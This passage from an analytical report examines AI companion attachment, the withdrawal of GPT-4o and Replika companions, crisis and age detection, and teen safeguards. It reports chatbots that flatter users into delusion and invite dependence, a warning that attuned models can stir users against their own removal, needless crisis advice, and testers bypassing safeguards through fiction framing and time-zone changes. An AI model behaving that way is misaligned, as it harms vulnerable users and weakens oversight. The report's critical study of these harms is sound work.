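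They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that either turned their companion cold or left it the same. Some participants read that they could restore the old companion. The table gives their average mourning on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
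| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Offering people a way back to the old companion made the loss easier to bear, but most of the mourning remained. The offer also nearly doubled mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a change. In a similar experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised mourning slightly, from 13.9 to 21.4. Participants only imagined these losses, so real ones could feel better or worse.

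On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions, including the erotic role play. No rules that applied to Replika at the time required continuity, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), so users depended on Luka's goodwill and its wish to keep subscribers.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had told businesses that build on its models through its developer API that they could keep using the old ones, but it did not offer this to ChatGPT's own users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes stating that old conversations would open in GPT-5. Wu (2026) recalls in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy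 at the launch event.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely to foster unhealthy emotional reliance, so the company had probably meant to reduce some of what users missed. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI partly restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, as NYU Stern noted, and by 12 August everyone on a paid plan could select it again. Altman admitted that withdrawing models so suddenly "was a mistake", in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

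Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that getting a lost companion back now cost $20 a month, which left behind many vulnerable users who didn't pay. It also meant that OpenAI was charging people for access to a model they had become attached to.

OpenAI tried to make the newer models easier to like. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

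The announcement left out another reason. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, cites people briefed on the decision as saying that OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. By then the company also faced lawsuits over the model. If safety was part of the reason, users should have been told, because someone who thinks he lost a harmless friend to cost-cutting has little reason to reconsider what it told him.

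The same report describes Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer who said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and who cried when he heard it would be withdrawn. It also cites the Human Line Project, a support group that had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for so long that it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no worse than others. But the two accounts are compatible, because a model that readily affirms users can comfort one person and confirm another's delusion.

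### How many people did 0.1% represent?

In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) applied the 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. In *Why the GPT-4o Backlash Proves AI Companions Are More Dangerous*, AIChief applied it to about 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which user total it had used.

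The lower estimate is slightly too low if the weekly total is right. Each weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one day, so an average day has at least 800 ÷ 7 ≈ 114 million users, and 0.1% of that is 114,000. If people used it three days a week, as in the earlier example, the answer would be about 343,000. So the true number was probably between 114,000 and 800,000.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Most of ChatGPT's users had lost the option to choose it in August. Those who still could were paying at least $20 a month and had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Someone who turned to GPT-4o once a week, on bad nights, would be missing from the count on most days. We can also learn little from the percentage about how much each user stood to lose.

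### What the Keep4o campaign asked for

Users who wanted GPT-4o back gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a Syracuse University study, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with 6% doing both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had spent months building their creative work around the model's habits.

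The 27% has become the best-known figure about the campaign, but it is a share of posts, which came from only 381 accounts. Nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so we can't conclude that the other 73% came from people who felt no attachment. People also write more dramatically when they are trying to change a company's mind.

Lai also found that protest was more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice. Of these, 27.7% made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 51.6% did. Talk of grief and friendship didn't vary in this way. Some link is unsurprising because both measures pick up language about choice and control. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by letting people choose when to switch, even if it couldn't have avoided the sadness.

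Wu's study covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, 42% were requests for access to GPT-4o, about 12% were for a fairer transition, and only 1% were for compensation or similar redress. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has so far checked only its coding of users' reasons, on 200 posts, so the exact percentages may change, but users were clearly asking for more than the return of their old model.

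Neither study tracked how users fared after losing GPT-4o. Some clinicians expected users to grieve as if they had lost a friend, and one user, a former family therapist, feared suicides. Nobody can properly weigh these possible harms against the harm the retirement prevented without knowing how common each was.

The campaign also affected safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model intending it. OpenAI reversed its decision within a day in August 2025. A company that expects a similar protest may delay withdrawing a model it knows is harmful.

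### What the alternatives cost

Advance notice costs the least money. In March 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' warning in its *Model Release Notes* before removing GPT-5 Thinking mini, a minor model, from the menu. GPT-4o's users had received half as much notice. But a harmful model continues to do harm during the notice period. At the average rate OpenAI reported for all users, between 80 and 560 of GPT-4o's remaining daily users would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in any week. This estimate is rough because these weren't average users and GPT-4o wouldn't have caused every case. Still, the risk of further harm explains why a company might choose two weeks' notice over three months'.

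A transition period lets people get to know the new model while they still have the old one. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to start comparing models as soon as Anthropic announces a retirement, and to ask Claude to write instructions for itself based on the conversations they valued most. The company has to pay to run both models in the meantime.

Paying users kept GPT-4o for six more months after August, but they weren't given an end date. Altman said in October that it would stay available to paying adults, at least for the time being. This kind of uncertainty may be bad for people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines about 800 Reddit posts on losing AI companions. Users who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final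 were more likely to reflect and move on. People who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find more closure. The study only covers what people posted, and those who recovered quickly may have stopped posting.

This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, in which being able to go back reduced mourning. But that experiment measured people's reactions only once, and to an imagined update. Being able to go back may ease the loss at first and still keep someone hoping long afterward. A transition whose end date is fixed and announced at the start would probably give users most of the comfort with less of the false hope.

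Legacy access, in which a company keeps an old model available to those who want it, is more expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models kept available. This is probably because each model needs its own computing capacity, even when few people use it. The people who choose the old model probably include those most attached to it, so any remaining risk falls on them. Luka partly addressed this by offering the old version only to earlier users, which meant no new users could come to depend on it.

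OpenAI tried to make access to its older models safer. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. This protected some people in distress, but it also removed GPT-4o when its admirers most wanted it. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made demands objected to this switching or to other changes in the model's behaviour.

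Anthropic officially retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets all paying users talk to it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users loved it, and says it was the company's most aligned model when it came out in 2024. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its public models for as long as the company exists, but hasn't promised continued access to any others. Continued access makes more sense for a model like this than for one its maker considers hard to keep safe.

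Some Keep4o supporters want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that they can run it themselves. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a 7 October proposal to release the finished model but not the training data or methods. OpenAI would not have to pay to run the model, but it could no longer add safeguards, check users' ages or withdraw it. This makes release the riskiest option for a model that has worsened people's delusions.

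Letting users export memories is cheap by comparison. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users moving chat logs, character descriptions and saved memories to other services, and one had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. Exporting wouldn't work for the user who thinks Rui exists only in GPT-4o. It also makes customers less dependent on the company that stores their memories. The main safety risk is that the exported file can carry a user's delusion to a service with weaker safeguards. Anyone who obtains the file can also read the secrets in it.

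Changing the tone gradually might be easier on users than a sudden change. The Replika experiment tested only an abrupt change, so it gives no evidence about how well a gradual one would work. A gradual change would also leave the harmful trait in place for longer, and if the company didn't tell users about it, they would notice their companion growing distant without knowing why. Adjustable warmth seems better because users can see and choose the setting. Its safety depends on whether the company can increase warmth without also making the assistant agree with users more, which proved difficult in several of the training experiments.

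### Duties of continuity

Lai argues that a company that deliberately designs its product as a companion takes on duties about how the relationship ends. This seems right, and the same duties should apply to a company that didn't plan the attachment but knows about it and earns money from it. Such a company should announce the date of the change, give its real reasons, let people take their records with them, and offer extra help to its heaviest users. It shouldn't have to keep a harmful model running because people love it, and in an emergency it may have to withdraw one overnight. Even then, it can explain what it did and help people afterwards.

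OpenAI has taken a long time to retire GPT-4o. It was due to switch off the model's oldest API version on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date for the model's removal from the API. People have also become attached to its successors. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement was worse and called the change "painful", as Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Companies now replace models so often that they will have to handle users' sense of loss as part of ordinary upgrades, even when nothing was wrong with the old model.

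## What do safeguards cost in privacy, freedom and usefulness?

A company can add safeguards that act only when a user seems to be in danger or under age, instead of changing its assistant for everybody. Most people then keep the assistant they like. But the company has to use what people type, and when they type it, to judge who needs protection, and it will sometimes be wrong. Some people in danger will get no help, and others will lose some privacy or a useful answer for no good reason.

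### Why most crisis alarms could be false

Crisis detection relies on a classifier, a program that scores a conversation for signs of danger and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A flag might make the assistant show a hotline number, answer more carefully or send the conversation to staff. A lower threshold flags more people in danger but also more people who are fine.

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. Take a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users:

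- 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- 998,500 are not at risk, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985.

That makes about 11,300 flags, of which only 12% are correct. People who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If specificity rose to 99.9% with no loss of sensitivity, 57% of the flags would be correct. In practice, though, a company that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will usually miss more people in danger.

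Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does when a conversation is flagged. There are about seven false alarms for each correct flag. Showing a hotline number to seven people who don't need it seems a small harm if it reaches one who does, but frightening seven families is a much larger one. Having staff check every flag isn't practical. With 1.2 billion weekly users, this detector would raise 13.6 million flags a week, and at five minutes each the company would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers. It would have to limit human review to a much smaller set of conversations.

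### Letting staff read a conversation

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that uses human review. An adult user can name one other adult as their contact, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that seems seriously worrying, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in with the user, but includes none of the chat.

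OpenAI promises on its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that staff won't review a conversation for this purpose unless the user has seen the warning. This protects users, but the warning comes after they have typed the words. Someone who told ChatGPT because they thought no human would hear may regret it and say less next time, which would give the software less information to work with.

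Human review protects families from false alarms, but it reduces users' privacy. If staff checked every flag from the hypothetical detector, they would read roughly eight private conversations to find one person at risk. Users who sign up have at least agreed to this.

OpenAI supports the feature with expert advice that social connection protects people against suicide. That is a good reason to want people to have someone to turn to, but it isn't evidence that a message from OpenAI leads to a helpful conversation. The feature also does nothing for people who have nobody to name, who may well include lonely people who talk to ChatGPT late at night.

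### Guessing who is a child

OpenAI doesn't verify users' ages when they sign up, as ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) notes. Since January 2026 it has used age prediction software to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age.

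The software has missed many minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that it took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the number missed would be:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

The true number was probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections whatever the software predicts. The rate also dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved it since.

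The software can also make the opposite error and class adults as minors. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, roughly 800 million of them adults, so misjudging 1% of adults would affect 8 million people. If the software also correctly identified 88 million minors, 92% of the accounts it classed as under 18 would belong to minors. The hypothetical crisis detector also wrongly flags 1%, but most of its flags are false because only one user in 667 shows signs of suicidal planning, while about one in nine was a minor.

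An adult mistaken for a minor gets an assistant that avoids subjects such as graphic violence and romantic role play. A 40-year-old novelist might find that it will no longer help with a murder scene. To undo this, she has to send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days and OpenAI never receives it, though OpenAI gets her date of birth or an estimate of her age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults objecting to this as an invasion of privacy. Users who don't verify their age also give up some privacy, because OpenAI keeps analysing their habits to estimate it. Verifying stops the analysis, but the option isn't available to every account.

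A child mistaken for an adult uses the adult version, without the protections designed for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, tested how quickly OpenAI would notice such a child. Testers opened accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

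In *Not safe for kids*, an Axios report by Fried (2026), OpenAI said that an age prediction can take up to two weeks because it deliberately waits for several signals, and that it applies some extra content protections in the meantime. The test lasted only a week, so it doesn't show that the software would have failed given the full two weeks. OpenAI also has good reason not to react to a single sentence, since the novelist might write a page in the voice of a 13-year-old. But when a user repeatedly gives her age as 13 and talks about her homework, OpenAI's own rule about defaulting to the safer version should apply well before two weeks have passed.

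OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it classes as under 18. It therefore loses money when it mistakes an adult on the free plan for a minor, and may gain some when it mistakes a teenager for an adult. There is no evidence here that this incentive has influenced where OpenAI sets the threshold, but it gives outsiders a reason to want both error rates published.

### What changes for teenagers

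On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that it switches on for users it believes are 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promises stronger safeguards around subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, along with study tools, break reminders and more alerts for parents. It also says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

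Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. ChatGPT refused requests for romantic and sexual role play both before and after. Its answers to 168 prompts about everyday social life and growing up hardly changed. It said its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

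OpenAI also lets teenagers make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally no matter what the assistant is allowed to claim about itself. Banning the assistant from claiming feelings is therefore only part of preventing reliance.

Common Sense Media seems to take the ban too far when it objects even to phrases such as "that sounds upsetting" because they suggest that ChatGPT has a mind. That phrase is mainly about the teenager's experience, and an assistant that couldn't say it might sound cold to a frightened 14-year-old. A ban on "I missed you" is easier to justify, because that phrase invites her to look after the software.

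The same test gives the best evidence here on how replies change in a crisis. Child psychiatrists chose in advance 201 prompts where the reply should point the teenager towards help, and testers recorded what each reply contained.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
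| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

With 201 prompts, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance, though the fall in how often replies named a hotline probably isn't. Replies about depression named one 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after, while for substance use the figure rose from 4% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences.

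OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true, because a count of hotline displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it shows hotlines to people who don't need them. In the test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. Teenagers who see such advice too often may stop reading it.

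The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. When a tester posing as a girl with an eating disorder asked for the fewest calories she could live on, ChatGPT wouldn't give a figure. But it kept talking to her, recognised that her symptoms were dangerous, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. A flat refusal would also have withheld the calorie figure, but it could have left a real girl feeling she had said something shameful. A hotline number alone might not have made her feel heard.

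The fall in ChatGPT's questions may be a case of a safeguard causing a new problem. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) had criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. A year later, ChatGPT had stopped asking most of its questions, including those that check whether a teenager is safe, such as whether she feels faint. We don't know whether OpenAI removed them in response to the criticism. But a company that trained its model to ask fewer questions of any kind would get this result, because "Are you safe right now?" and "Want to tell me more?" both count as questions.

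### Long conversations and break reminders

The 2025 assessment covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. In short exchanges, they often responded suitably to clear statements of distress. In longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use them, they missed warning signs, were sidetracked by other topics and became much less safe. This is probably because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After two hours of friendly chat, the most natural continuation is more friendly chat, and an alarming remark from the first ten minutes is a small part of the text.

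OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Common Sense Media has changed its tests since 2025, so its two assessments can't show how much ChatGPT has improved, but the later one still found serious lapses. A tester using a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget what they had said. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended talking to an adult. Letting users delete memories normally protects their privacy, but in this case it removed the information ChatGPT would have needed to recognise the danger next time.

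In another conversation, a tester posed as a teenager who had been awake for four days and was hearing voices. The tester was well into describing these symptoms when ChatGPT displayed a request to choose between two replies. OpenAI was collecting feedback on a new version from someone who appeared to be psychotic. The company would lose very little data if it switched off such requests once a conversation looked like a crisis.

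Break reminders are the least intrusive safeguard, but they rarely appeared in the test. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none during three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts across several chats. ChatGPT seems to track the length of each chat rather than a person's total time. If the adult version works the same way, the lonely man could talk until morning without a reminder by opening a new chat every hour. Counting time across chats would fix that, and OpenAI already knows when he is online. The test doesn't show whether people stop when they see a reminder, and he may well ignore one at two in the morning.

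### When should a parent be told?

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. A parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change certain settings and receive alerts about possible suicide, self-harm, violence or eating disorders, but can't read the conversations. Teenagers therefore keep a good deal of privacy, but they can also get around the rules. Common Sense Media's testers got past the blocked hours by changing the device's time zone. Torney and Radesky add that, judging by social media, most families never use such controls.

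To find out what triggers an alert, the testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Four alerts did arrive for accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects.

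Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI said instead that linking accounts takes several hours to take effect and that most of the testing happened before then. This would also account for the pattern, because the older accounts had been linked for longer. But some of the new accounts had passed the three-hour mark, and Fowler, who works at the institute that ran the test, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that alerts also failed well beyond that window. The delay therefore probably explains only some of the missing alerts. It is also a weakness in itself, since a worried parent may link the accounts on the evening when an alert is most needed.

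A second, smaller test also found few alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that a campaign group set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada. The Irish parent account received two alerts, the British account one, and the other two none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although the researchers had also asked about eating disorders and drugs.

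This group judged 41% of the replies to its 120 opening prompts harmful. Researchers then disguised the requests ChatGPT had handled safely, for example as homework or fiction. About seven in ten of those now drew harmful replies, which raised the overall figure to 82%. Common Sense Media, by contrast, found that ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The definitions differ, since the campaign group counted a reply as harmful if it contained enabling information, even alongside a warning or a hotline number. That standard is fair for a child who skips the warning, but the 41% therefore includes replies that also offered a warning or a source of help.

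Neither group is disinterested. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) names the campaign group as the Center for Countering Digital Harm and reports that its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so its criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the company.

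More alerts wouldn't always be better. One of Common Sense Media's test characters, Amara, is a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and who lives with an abusive father. She talks to ChatGPT about ending her life and says that her father would hurt her if he found out. ChatGPT sends no alert, which Common Sense Media counts as a failure, but an alert to the linked parent might have gone to him. An adult in her position could choose a friend as a trusted contact. Amara would be safer if she could name an aunt or a school counsellor, and if trained staff checked who would receive the alert before sending it.

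## What reasons have companies given for their choices, and do they hold?

A company should be able to explain why it does or doesn't override what users want. OpenAI has explained itself more often than its rivals. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) admitted that the three aims in the title conflict. He put safety first for teenagers, but wanted to give adults as much freedom as possible without causing harm. He also promised features to keep conversations private even from OpenAI's staff, with exceptions such as a threat to someone's life.

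### "Treat our adult users like adults"

This is OpenAI's internal phrase for the principle. As examples, Altman said ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should if an adult asks. He also said that by default it shouldn't explain how to commit suicide, but that it should help an adult write a story depicting one. In October 2025 he extended the principle to erotica for verified adults, a plan OpenAI later halted. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

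The slogan has a good argument behind it. Adults don't need permission to read a bleak novel or stay up all night, and a company with hundreds of millions of users knows little about what is good for any one of them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI adds a worry about its own power. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

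Restrictions also burden people who don't need them. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI's mental health precautions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning and 0.15% show signs of strong attachment. Together that is 0.37% of users, or less if some people are in more than one group. As a rough estimate, a colder tone for everyone would therefore affect at least 269 people without these signs for each person with them.

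But the choices this principle protects depend on people having reasonably accurate information and being able to stop using the assistant, and an assistant can undermine both. Flattery distorts the information, especially when users mistake it for an objective opinion, as many did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Reliance makes it harder to stop. The lonely man who asks the assistant at two in the morning not to go is making a choice, but he may have been trying for weeks to resist it.

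This objection shouldn't be applied to everyone who is sad or alone. Most people who confide in an assistant can stop, and it would be insulting to treat them as if they couldn't, so a company needs some way to tell them apart from people who can't. Askell and Carlsmith propose in *Claude's Constitution* that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other support.

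The company and its model could both guess wrong about what the user would say on reflection, so it would be better to ask him. On a Sunday afternoon, the lonely man might say that these conversations are the best part of his week, which would be a strong case for not interrupting them. He might instead say that he wants to be asleep by midnight. An assistant that reminded him of this at midnight would be following his instructions, so it would respect his autonomy more than one that only obeyed his latest message.

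Respect for users' autonomy doesn't justify behaviour that nobody chose. HH's users hadn't asked for the flattery that arrived in an update. OpenAI has also applied the principle unevenly. It switched adults who had picked GPT-4o to another model during emotional conversations, and *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports complaints that it did so "without consent or notification". The switch may have been justified, but it overrode adults' choices for their own good, which the principle was supposed to rule out.

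Altman's argument about privacy has a similar gap. He wants conversations with AI to have the same kind of legal protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers. People do tell ChatGPT equally private things, but doctors and lawyers also owe duties to the people who confide in them. A company that wants the same protection should expect to take on some of those duties.

### Only a small share of users is at risk

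Altman wrote on X that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". In October 2025 OpenAI called the conversations that raise such concerns "extremely rare", and estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

This argument is strongest when assistants are compared with medicines. A drug that seriously harms one patient in a thousand may still deserve approval if it helps most of the others, and withdrawing it could do more harm than good. But drug makers have to test for rare harms, warn patients about them and report the cases that occur. If an assistant is judged like a drug, its maker should accept similar obligations.

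The percentages also leave out people who are vulnerable but not yet in trouble. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most at risk from constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people, roughly 70 to 210 times the number who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Most of them will never become seriously ill, with or without ChatGPT, so the larger range is no better as an estimate of harm, but it is closer to the number of people the assistant's manner might affect.

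Counting messages makes the problem look smaller still. OpenAI found signs of strong attachment in 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages. If those users sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages showed such signs:

0.03% ÷ 0.15% = 0.2

If they sent five times as many messages as the average user, the share would be about 4%. Either way, a small share of all messages can still be a large part of a few people's lives.

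The argument that problems affect a small share of users also applies only to crises and strong attachment. In studies of ordinary participants, flattering advice made people less willing to apologise, and a month of personal conversations changed where people preferred to take their troubles. These effects are much milder than psychosis, but a company can't dismiss them as affecting only a few vulnerable users.

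If few people are in danger, that is a reason to aim safeguards narrowly, but not to delay them. Some narrow safeguards, such as the safety summaries that OpenAI tested, seem to have little downside for other users. Improving the answers also helps, without turning anyone away. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

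### Some harms appear only after release

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It later concluded that it would learn more by releasing systems gradually and studying how people used them. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the strongest version of this claim, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

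Much of this is true. Small trials miss rare harms, and volunteers in a laboratory don't talk to an assistant every night for a year. In March 2026 OpenAI said that one reason its models fail to follow the Model Spec is that some situations "only show up at scale". Users' quick complaints about HH also taught OpenAI something its own review had missed.

However, a company learns from a release only if it looks for the harm. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress. OpenAI also had several warnings before then, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe:

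| Year | Warning | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Replika, then built on OpenAI's technology, had users who said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings | Another company's customers |
| About 2020 | OpenAI's model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts | Tests by Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI |
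| 2021 | Models might pursue human approval at the expense of everything else | A researcher's analysis |
| 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a columnist that it loved him | Public release |
| 2024 | People testing ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" | Outside testers with early access |

Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and OpenAI couldn't have learned from any of these five warnings how many people a flattering model might harm. Two of them also came from products already in use, which supports OpenAI's view that releasing products is a way to learn. But the lesson about attachment had already come from Replika, which had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so OpenAI didn't need hundreds of millions of users to learn it.

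The 2020 warnings led to an argument inside OpenAI much like the later one about adult freedom. Krueger and some others thought it risky to let Replika use the company's models, while other employees thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

Releasing a product to learn from its use also assumes that the company can correct its mistakes. It can usually fix a coding assistant by restoring the previous version and apologising, but users of a warm companion may already be attached to the faulty behaviour, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o. Such a release becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts.

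This is a reason to start with a small group who know what they are trying, watch for specific harms and decide in advance what result would end the trial. OpenAI's principles allow this. The company writes that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it may limit some future systems to trusted users. It was thinking mainly of more dangerous capabilities, but the same caution makes sense for a new personality.

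### People come back because the product helps

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks return visits, which it treats as a sign that people find the product useful. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people will subscribe long term if ChatGPT helps them.

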